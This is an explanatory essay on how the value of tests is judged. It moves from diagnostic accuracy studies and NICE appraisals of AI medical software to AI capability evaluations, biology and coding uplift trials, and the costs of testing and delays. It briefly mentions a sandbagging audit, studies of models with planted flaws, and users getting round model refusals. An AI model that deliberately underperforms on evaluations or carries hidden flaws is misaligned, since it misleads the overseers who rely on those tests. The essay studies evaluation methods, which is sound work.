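Now suppose the extra cases are milder and benefit half as much. Their risk without treatment could be only 15%, with treatment still removing a third of it and leaving 10%. Or their risk could be 30%, with treatment removing only a sixth of it and leaving 25%. Either way, the new test prevents one stroke for every 2,000 people tested.

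The 18 extra people with false alarms also get the treatment. Suppose it causes a harm as bad as a stroke in 2% of people who don't have the condition. The 30% and 20% figures already include any such harm to people who have it. The table gives the results per 1,000 people tested.

| Assumption | Extra cases treated | Extra people treated needlessly | Strokes prevented | Serious harms caused | Net benefit |
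|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cases respond like known ones | 10 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Extra cases benefit half as much | 10 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| They benefit half as much, and doctors treat 70% of the extra positives | 7 | 12.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Extra cases do not benefit | 10 | 18 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

Halving the effect of treatment removes more than three quarters of the net benefit, because the harm from false alarms stays the same. If the treatment harmed 3% of healthy people instead of 2%, the new test would still do good if the treatment had its full effect, but would do slight harm if it had half that effect. An accuracy study could not show which assumption about the effect is right.

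The third row allows for doctors who don't act on every result. Economic models often leave out this possibility. Every model in the case study from *Evidence synthesis and linkage for modelling the cost effectiveness of diagnostic tests* assumed that doctors would treat everyone who tested positive.

Because of the dilution effect, a trial comparing the two tests directly would need about 660,000 people. A trial of the treatment in only the extra cases would provide the one piece of evidence the chain lacks. If treatment cut their risk from 15% to 10%, this trial would need about 1,400 patients, although researchers would have to test around 140,000 people to find them.

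### Changed decisions as a stand-in for health

Researchers who can't follow patients for years often measure whether a test changes treatment, and take that as a sign of benefit. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* gives two conditions for doing so. The test must be more accurate than current practice, so that the changes in treatment are mostly based on correct results. Those changes must also improve health.

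The evidence needed for the second condition depends on how the test changes treatment. If it leads doctors to treat more people, researchers need to know that the extra patients with the disease benefit, and that this outweighs the harm to people with false positives. If it leads doctors to treat fewer people, the danger is that patients with false negatives miss treatment they need. A rapid clotting test in the operating theatre, for example, can spare patients an unnecessary plasma transfusion. A false negative should do little harm there, because surgeons would still give plasma to a patient who was visibly bleeding too much.

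Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for breast cancer shows how such a chain can fail. MRI finds additional tumours in the breast that other scans miss, and some women then have more extensive surgery. This might control the cancer better, but some women have the larger operation because of a false positive, and it was uncertain whether more surgery helped even those who were correctly diagnosed. MRI could also plausibly have reduced the number of women who needed a second operation, but a randomised trial later found that adding MRI did not reduce repeat operations. A reviewer who relied only on the scan's greater sensitivity, or on the changes it made to treatment, would have been too optimistic about this outcome.

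A chain of evidence that runs through treatment can also miss benefits that don't come from changes in treatment. In a trial on low back pain, MRI and CT scans made doctors more confident but did not change their treatment plans. Patients who had the scans still did slightly better, which the researchers attributed to reassurance. In the X-ray trial described earlier, patients with back pain felt worse after imaging, so imaging may not always reassure patients. Detecting either effect requires measuring patients' health directly.

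### From a benchmark to a user

Research on medical chatbots has measured several links in such a chain. In these studies the AI system is the diagnostic aid, and the benchmark tests whether it is good enough to use. Bean and colleagues ran a trial in which members of the public used LLMs to identify the conditions in medical scenarios and decide what kind of care to seek. According to Raman and colleagues, the models working alone named the conditions correctly in 95% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56%. When people used the same models, the figures fell to 34% and 44%, and people without an LLM did just as well.

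A hospital that relied on the 95% figure would have assumed several links without evidence. Raman and colleagues estimated how much each link contributed to the fall by changing one feature of the test at a time.

| Who supplies the information and the answer | Correct conditions | Points lost | Share of previous score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors write one complete prompt, the model answers | 95% | – | – |
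| Patients write one prompt, the model answers | 83% | 12 | 87% |
| Patients have a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 | 77% |
| Patients use the model and decide for themselves | 34% | 30 | 53% |

They attribute the first 31 points to "task" assumptions about whether the benchmark's questions resemble real conversations. Researchers can check these by collecting conversations. They attribute the remaining 30 to "outcome" assumptions about what people do with the answers, which researchers can't check with any benchmark unless they have data on people's behaviour.

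The equal split depends on counting in percentage points. Each step passes on a proportion of the correct answers that reach it, and the last step lost almost half of them, a much larger proportion than either earlier step. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 62% of the fall. The 30 points were also calculated by subtraction, not measured directly, so they would include the effect of any difference between the benchmark and real conversations that the first two steps left out. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the steps can change what each one contributes, and that the numbers may not apply elsewhere. On either measure, a benchmark with perfectly realistic conversations would have predicted 64%, nearly twice the actual result.

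Other systems may lose performance at different links. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Hager and colleagues in which models that did well in medical licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on cases from real hospital records. The study involved no decisions by patients. The exams gave the models all the information at once, whereas clinicians have to gather it.

To make such gaps visible, Raman and colleagues propose that designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" with every benchmark. It would record who wrote the questions, whether the questions contain all the necessary information, whether there is a conversation, and who makes the final decision. A hospital would then mark which of these match its own plans. Much like the Task Force's diagram, the card would identify missing links without supplying the evidence for them.

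### Multiplying towards a risk

For a dangerous capability, the chain runs from a model's test score to harm in the world. Risk models usually express the last part of it as a product:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

AI could increase any of the four by bringing in new attackers, letting each one make more attempts, helping more attempts succeed, or making each success more damaging. An analyst estimates the product with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

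A team led by the non-profit SaferAI published nine models of this kind in 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each breaks a type of cyberattack into steps and relates the four quantities to an AI model's scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. The scores are measured, but the team relied on the judgement of experts, and of LLMs playing the part of experts, to estimate what the scores imply for real attacks. It then used a simulation to combine the estimates and their uncertainty.

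The balance between data and judgement varies from link to link.

| Link | What data can show | What analysts have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on test tasks | Whether the tasks resemble a real attack |
| Help to an attacker | Results of uplift trials | Whether volunteers resemble attackers |
| Attackers and attempts | Records of past attacks, plentiful for fraud and very sparse for biological weapons | How many more people would try with AI |
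| Success | Known incidents and staged attacks | How many failed attempts nobody noticed |
| Damage | Losses from past incidents | The size of an attack without precedent |

Judgement can be badly wrong even about a link that researchers can measure. A risk model that used the median forecast for the Active Site trial would have overestimated the success rate of novices with LLMs by a factor of about five. Experts may do no better on the links that nobody can test.

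Errors also compound when analysts multiply estimates. If each of the four quantities could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 81 times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to about ninefold in each direction. That is too wide for a precise forecast, but it may be enough to tell a trivial risk from a grave one.

The transfer problem from medicine also arises here. Like the extra cases found by a more sensitive test, groups that attempt attacks only because AI helps them may differ from the group that supplied the data. Suppose 100 groups each attempt one attack a year and 10% succeed. AI then attracts 100 more groups that could not have attempted an attack without help, and perhaps only 1% of them succeed. The total is then 11 successful attacks a year, whereas applying the old success rate to all 200 attempts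 would predict 20.

Nor is the harm a model could do the same as the benefit of evaluating it. Suppose a dangerous model would add $100 million of harm a year. An evaluation detects the danger 80% of the time, managers act on 75% of warnings, the safeguard stops half of the harm, and a third of the attackers it stops do equal damage with another company's model. The evaluation then prevents:

$100 million × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.67 ≈ $20 million

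These numbers are invented, and no developer has published measured values for the whole chain. Studies of models with planted flaws give evidence about the first percentage, and attempts to break safeguards give evidence about the third. Estimating the second would require records of what managers decided and why, and the last depends on what other companies release. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with leaders in industry and government, lists frameworks connecting AI capabilities to their effects on cybersecurity and society among the field's priorities, but not among the ten that participants rated most important.

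A rough chain of estimates can still support a decision if large errors would not change that decision. If the evaluation and safeguard in this example cost $5 million a year, they would be worth having even if the estimate of harm prevented were three times too high. If they cost $18 million, a 15% error in any one link could reverse that conclusion, and somebody would need to measure the links before deciding.

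## How is a test's value to society judged?

An evaluation that prevents harm worth more than its cost may still be a poor use of money if the same amount would do more good elsewhere. Public health services address this problem with health technology assessment, a formal appraisal of a technology's effects, costs and wider consequences, which corresponds to level 6 in Fryback and Thornbury's scheme. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), one of the best-known appraisers, advises the National Health Service (NHS) on drugs, devices and tests.

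### The price of a year of health

An appraisal begins with a scope, which sets out who would have the test, for what purpose, and what it will be compared with. The comparator is usually what hospitals do now, because a test that is much better than no test may add little to the one they already use. If a new technology probably does at least as much good as its comparator at a similar or lower cost, NICE can compare costs alone. Otherwise, analysts estimate costs and health benefits together, usually with a decision model that combines results from separate studies and follows hypothetical patients through each option.

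A test's benefits are measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). To rate quality of life, NICE prefers a short questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Members of the public have judged how good or bad the possible states of health would be, and their judgments are used to convert each set of answers into a number. Full health scores 1, so ten years at 0.7 count as 7 QALYs.

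The main result is a ratio:

cost per QALY gained = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

Suppose 1,000 people have a new test instead of the old one. Testing, follow-up and treatment cost £60,000 more in total, and the patients gain 4 QALYs between them. The extra cost is £60,000 ÷ 4 = £15,000 per QALY gained.

NICE compares this figure with a threshold, which for many years was £20,000 to £30,000. In 2026 the government raised it to £25,000 to £35,000, but only for technology appraisals, most of which concern medicines. NICE assesses most diagnostics in a separate HealthTech programme. It has proposed using the higher threshold there too, but the government has not announced a decision. The new test in the example would meet either threshold.

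The reason for having a threshold is that the NHS could spend the money on other patients. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out that comparing the ratio with a threshold is mathematically equivalent to calculating a net health benefit:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − extra cost ÷ threshold

At £20,000 per QALY, the £60,000 could have produced 3 QALYs elsewhere, so the new test produces a net gain of 1 QALY. This calculation is right only if £20,000 would buy a QALY elsewhere, and an official threshold may not match the actual cost.

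| Assumption | Extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Net QALYs at £20,000 | Net QALYs at £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | £60,000 | 4 | £15,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Extra cases benefit half as much | £60,000 | 2 | £30,000 | −1 | 0 |
| Costs are 50% higher | £90,000 | 4 | £22,500 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both | £90,000 | 2 | £45,000 | −2.5 | −1 |

Analysts also vary all the uncertain numbers at once, thousands of times, and report the share of runs with a positive net benefit. They call this share the probability that the test is cost effective.

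### Software that looks for polyps

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) covers ten products that doctors use during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software highlights possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI product is the diagnostic tool, and the comparator is a colonoscopy without it.

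Outside analysts found 70 studies, mostly randomised trials. Few reported sensitivity, because the usual reference standard is ordinary colonoscopy, which the software is supposed to improve on. The studies instead reported the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp. The software raised this rate, but mostly by revealing small adenomas. One clinical expert told the committee that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. No product had a statistically significant effect for advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous.

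The analysts' model sorted imaginary patients into five groups, from people with nothing significantly wrong to people with bowel cancer. The colonoscopy either found their adenomas or missed some, and each outcome led to an estimate of lifetime costs and QALYs. The analysts estimated the software's sensitivity by raising that of ordinary colonoscopy in proportion to the detection rate. For some products they had only an overall detection rate, so they had to assume that the software improved detection of dangerous adenomas as much as it did for the rest.

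All nine products with a known price came out as cost effective, and eight came out as cheaper and better than ordinary colonoscopy. But the differences were very small, and each product had only about a 50% probability of being cost effective at a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

The committee also doubted some of the inputs. The analysts had left out the extra check-ups and laboratory work needed when doctors find more small polyps. They had also assumed patients' later colonoscopies would not use AI, which would leave out some benefits as well as some costs. The evidence that higher detection rates lead to less cancer came from before AI and might not apply to it, which is the usual weakness of linked evidence. The clinical experts thought doctors in those studies had probably improved their technique and so seen more of the bowel, which software cannot do for them.

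The committee was also concerned about fairness and practicality. Many trials had excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, whose bowels or polyps may look different, so NICE restricted the software to research use in these groups. One expert worried that ethnic minorities, who are less likely to attend screening, might be under-represented in the training images. The software added only a minute or two to the examination, though some doctors found it distracting. The committee could not tell whether doctors who rely on the software lose skill.

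NICE allowed hospitals to use six of the products for four years while the companies collect more evidence. It restricted the other four to research, and did the same for any use of the software to judge whether a polyp is dangerous. The decision did not rest on cost-effectiveness estimates alone. Three of the four restricted products had also come out as cost effective, but the committee did not trust those estimates because the products' trials had not shown a significant improvement in detection.

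### Regulators and payers

Eight of the ten products already had the certification they needed for sale. *Assessing value of innovative molecular diagnostic tests* (Akhmetov and Bubnov, 2015) describes the same gap for genetic and other molecular tests. Regulators usually want to know that the test measures what it should and that the result is associated with the disease, roughly levels 1 and 2. Payers mostly base their decisions on whether the test improves care.

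Regulators and payers ask for different evidence partly because they make different decisions. A regulator decides whether a company may sell a test at all, and can hold the company to its claims about accuracy more easily than to what doctors will do with the results. A payer has a limited budget, so buying a test that changes nothing takes money from patients who could have benefited. Requiring outcome trials before a test is sold would also keep many useful tests off the market. Claeys and colleagues report that a randomised trial of a diagnostic test often costs more than a million dollars even at a single centre, and that nearly half of such trials fail to recruit enough patients. The drawback of not requiring them is that a buyer without an appraiser like NICE may take permission to sell a test as proof that it is worth buying.

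Conditional coverage is a compromise between refusing a test and paying for it indefinitely. Hospitals can pay for the six polyp detectors out of ordinary NHS funds, but the companies have to arrange and finance the studies. NICE will check their progress every year and can withdraw its guidance if they don't meet these obligations. Conditional coverage makes most sense when the decision is close, because new evidence is then most likely to change it. But the most important outcome for polyp detectors is cancer diagnosed after a colonoscopy, which takes years to appear, so four years may not be enough to measure it. By then, doctors may also be reluctant to give up the software.

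NICE does not offer every promising product this arrangement. CaRi-Heart is software that predicts a patient's risk of dying from heart disease from inflammation on heart scans. NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* (2023) restricted it to research. NICE accepted that CaRi-Heart predicted risk better than a model based on traditional risk factors, but there was no clear plan for treating the people it identified, and the company had not set an NHS price. The software had passed level 2 but had little evidence at level 4. NICE approved it in December 2026, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026). *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimate that it could prevent one in eight cardiac deaths among people who have these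 scans, but that figure comes from modelling by the Oxford team behind the research, not from a trial that counted deaths.

Most AI products have received the earlier, more cautious response. *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 16 NICE documents, found that ten restricted the AI to research use because there was too little evidence.

### What an appraisal of AI testing would count

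An appraisal of a testing regime for general-purpose AI models would also need to compare it with the alternative. If a government is considering compulsory tests by an outside body, the alternative is whatever developers already do voluntarily. The appraisers should therefore credit the new regime only with catching dangers that developers' own tests would have missed or that developers would have ignored.

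| Effect | What to count | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing | Evaluators' time, computing, laboratory trials | Developers or taxpayers |
| Delay | Value of the new model over the one already in use | Users and the developer |
| False alarms | Lost uses and needless safeguards | Users and the developer |
| Harm averted | Attacks and accidents prevented by acting on results | The public, including people abroad |
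| False reassurance | Extra harm when people drop their guard after a good result | The public and businesses using the model |
| Harm done by testing | Break-ins during tests, dangerous details in reports | Outsiders |

The harm from false reassurance is easy to overcount. If a dangerous model passes a test and then does harm, most of that harm would have happened without the test. The test causes only the additional harm, such as harm that occurs because a bank read the safety report and stopped monitoring the model.

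The total depends on whose costs the appraisers count. Akhmetov and Bubnov note that an analysis from a government's perspective may leave out costs to patients or insurers. An AI developer's own calculation would include staff, computing and lost sales but little of the harm to strangers, so it would favour less testing than a calculation for society as a whole.

The sandbagging audit took 240 person-hours, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At $150 an hour, that is $36,000 for the audit and roughly $100,000 for the review. Each figure covers staff time for a single study and excludes computing. A laboratory trial like Active Site's would cost far more.

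Delay could easily cost more than the staff. Suppose a new model is worth $5 million a day more to its users than their current one. A four-week wait then costs them $140 million, 1,400 times the cost of the four-month review. The $5 million figure is invented, but if it is even roughly right, evaluators should worry less about their wage bill than about finishing before the planned release date. The calculation also assumes that the model is safe, and if it isn't, the wait may be the main benefit.

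### A delay of six weeks, or of three days

Forecasters have recently tried to estimate what slowing AI development achieves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation that include compulsory testing and auditing. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

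The estimate is so much shorter than six weeks partly because Anthropic's other research continued. Rules that apply to every new AI model have larger effects in the same kind of modelling. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

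| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

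Lifland's figures and those of Gould and Bostock come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent. Lifland also stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

All these estimates measure the value of a delay rather than the value of a test. No failed evaluation led Anthropic to postpone training, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. To judge a test's value, analysts would also need to know how often its results lead to a delay that would not have happened otherwise. An evaluation that caused a six-week delay for one model in five would postpone dangerous capabilities by an average of about half a day per model.

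Even the length of the delay is uncertain, because it depends on what Anthropic would have done without the pause. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have spent those weeks on later stages of training other models anyway. If so, the true delay is shorter than six weeks.

Days of postponement are also a surrogate outcome, like the adenoma detection rate. Three days are worth very little if nobody uses them to prepare. But the estimate leaves out what Anthropic wanted the time for. If better security stops a single theft of a dangerous model, the delay could be well worth it even if it postponed nothing. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be a substantial loss for Anthropic and still gain the world little time,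 as the AI Futures Project says.

### Disasters that may never happen

NICE's analysts could look up how often colonoscopies miss adenomas. But the largest benefit of testing AI models may be preventing a disaster that has never happened, so analysts have to assume its probability, and a small change in that assumption can reverse the result of an appraisal.

Suppose a testing regime costs $200 million a year and prevents $50 million of ordinary harm, such as fraud. It then has to justify the other $150 million by preventing disasters. If the disaster in question would do $1 trillion of damage, the regime breaks even when it lowers the yearly probability by:

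$150 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.015 percentage points

The forecasters and experts who saw the results of the Active Site trial put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2%. If that were the yearly risk, the regime would have to prevent about one in thirteen of all such outbreaks, including those in which AI played no part. That is perhaps conceivable, but if the risk were 0.02%, the regime would have to prevent three quarters of them, which is not. No trial could establish which probability is right. In Rosenberg's study, the sceptical and concerned groups' median estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 250.

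A break-even calculation is still useful because it shows supporters and opponents of the regime what they have to believe. It does not settle whether society should pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. NICE's thresholds already include some judgements of this kind. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, which allows the NHS to pay up to ten times the usual price.

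AI testing also has no independent body like NICE to appraise whether a testing regime is worth its costs. In the polyp appraisal, outside analysts built the economic model, a committee judged it, and the companies could comment but not decide. A developer that tests its own AI model often chooses the tests, interprets the results and weighs what a delay would cost its business. Government testing would remove some of that conflict of interest, but an agency that runs the tests would not be the best judge of whether they are worth having.

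Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary, secretive judgements. Lifland supports giving the government that power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is so immature. NICE's committee also had to make contested judgements, because it was working with a 50% probability and a model it only partly trusted. But it published its reasons, so a company or patient who disagrees can see which assumption to challenge.

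## Which levels do AI evaluations reach today?

Appraising AI evaluations the way NICE appraised polyp detectors would require evidence at every level. Most published research on AI evaluations is at levels 1 and 2, and much of it is discouraging. This research covers capability benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, tests of behaviour such as deception, and tests of safeguards.

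### Would a second test give the same score?

At level 1, an evaluation's score should depend little on luck or other things unrelated to the model. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 61% to 79%, so a rival that scores 75% may be no better. Few benchmark designers check for this kind of error. In a review of 445 benchmarks from leading AI venues, only 16% of the papers did any statistical testing of the benchmark (cited in Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*).

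Scores also depend on how evaluators ask the questions. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe an experiment in which the performance of 15 leading models fell by about 39% on average when researchers gave instructions over several turns of a conversation instead of all at once. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, note that evaluations of a model's values can give very different results depending on simple experimental design choices. They want more precise measurement partly because developers must leave larger safety margins when measurement is imprecise.

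Sometimes a scoring rule doesn't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a refusal to answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a virology test in which a model's refusal scored zero. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacked the knowledge or declined to share it. The difference matters because users may find a way around a refusal.

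Graders make mistakes too, and the grader is now often another LLM. ImpactBench uses one to judge 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users. When human experts reviewed a sample, the majority disagreed with the LLM judge in about one case in six. The 83.3% agreement rate is still well above the roughly 50% expected by chance.

Suppose a judge gets one verdict in six wrong, for good and bad behaviour alike. A model that behaves well 90% of the time would score about 77%, and one that behaves well 80% of the time would score 70%, so the measured gap would be a third smaller than the real one. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If a model does something harmful in 1% of conversations, the judge would flag about 17% of all conversations, and only about one flag in 20 would be correct. People could remove the false alarms by reading every flagged conversation, but they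 would still miss the harmful ones that the judge had passed.

### What does a high score mean?

A perfectly repeatable benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. In the review of 445 benchmarks, 21.7% of the papers did not define what they claimed to measure, and nearly all had at least one weakness in validity (how well a test measures what it is supposed to). Without a definition of the target condition, nobody can choose a reference standard.

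A benchmark's name can also suggest a higher level than the benchmark reaches. ImpactBench is about AI's effects on people, the subject of level 5, but it uses simulated users and measures only whether a model does things that experts consider good or bad for people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers will ultimately have to relate such behaviour to outcomes in real people.

Testing a model with real users can give very different results from a benchmark, as in the Bean trial of medical chatbots. For dangerous capabilities, the nearest equivalent is an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people. That result is useful in itself, but it is evidence about a cheaper test, such as a set of virology questions, only if someone compares the test's scores with the trial's results.

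### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, the largest uplift trial in a biology laboratory. The trial's results surprised most forecasters. The researchers recruited 153 novices from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to the internet group and 77 to the LLM group, which could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers off.

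Participants worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only four people in the LLM group and five in the internet group did so. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, more people in the LLM group than in the internet group completed the step.

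So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis they devised afterwards pooled all five tasks and estimated that LLM users were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect on such tasks, but it can't distinguish no effect from a doubling. Even so, Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

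The result is surprising because one of the available models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when an answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Participants who used the LLMs more did no better at cell culture, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

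Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and concluded that missing hands-on skill is only part of the explanation. One step in assembling DNA was to choose the right pieces from a list, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

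The models had often given wrong advice at this step. Models that beat experts on the virology questions had therefore failed at a task well suited to them, which counts against those questions as a measure of practical help. The trial's result also may not hold for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

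### The same generation of models on a computer

Zhang and colleagues used some of the same models in their study, but all the work was on a computer. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices answered about 5% correctly with the internet alone and just over 17% with LLMs, so accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

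On the virology troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, while experts without LLMs scored 22.2%. These results are tentative because only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, while the other 47 participants did the programming tasks. The ten also alternated between working with and without LLMs instead of following a random order.

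The study also shows that a model's own score is a poor guide to what its users can do. On a test of molecular biology, models scored 49.2% on their own, but novices using them scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the best model scored 21.1% on its own, but novices with LLMs scored 27.8%. Evaluators therefore can't estimate users' scores by subtracting a fixed amount for human error from the model's score.

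*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier biology trials, most of which were smaller. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | LLM and web, or web only | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 and web, or web only | At most mild uplift, not significant |
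| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Three groups, testing two versions of Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work with or without Claude | No evidence of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | LLMs and web, or web only, on a computer | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | LLMs and web, or web only, in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with LLMs, 6.6% without |

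The same list includes Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people with the model did 2.53 times as well as those without it, compared with 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Anthropic reported no statistical test for these ratios. The ratios contributed to the decision to give Opus 4 stronger safeguards.

### From an uplift trial to a check on a cheaper test

The two 2026 trials don't together make a level 2 study, with the computer-based questions as the test and the laboratory as the reference standard. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the two trials had different participants and tasks, so they don't establish that the questions gave a false positive. The people in Hong's LLM group could also use whichever models they liked, so the trial produced one result for all the models together. It can't show whether a model with a higher score gives more help.

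A proper check would need a separate group of novices for each of several models. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Testing six models against a control group would take about 3,000 novices, nearly 20 times as many as Active Site recruited. Using easier tasks or counting completed steps would reduce that number, but the results would be less direct evidence of the danger that evaluators care about.

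A smaller programme may be feasible. In a note published by METR (2026), an organiser of the Active Site trial proposes running such trials about every six months to validate the benchmarks that developers use for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million. Two well-known biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build, so a benchmark is not always cheaper than a trial, although developers can rerun it on new models. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The organiser concedes that the plan suits only releases that a developer can reverse, but also hopes that Active Site will grow, and so has an interest in the proposal. The plan is still the most practical route to level 2 evidence for biology tests.

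### Programmers who won't work without AI

A different difficulty in trials of programmers is that people no longer want to be in the control group. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result was a useful warning against inferring productivity from coding benchmarks, but it applies to tools from early 2025.

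METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

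One solution is to give everybody AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Researchers can use this design to validate benchmarks by checking whether the model with the higher score helps people more. The design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and this study was a pilot on a single task.

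Other evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research is hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and people often answer such questions inaccurately. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to confidential information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can read METR's main conclusions but can't repeat the reasoning. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Benchmarks are not making up for the missing evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

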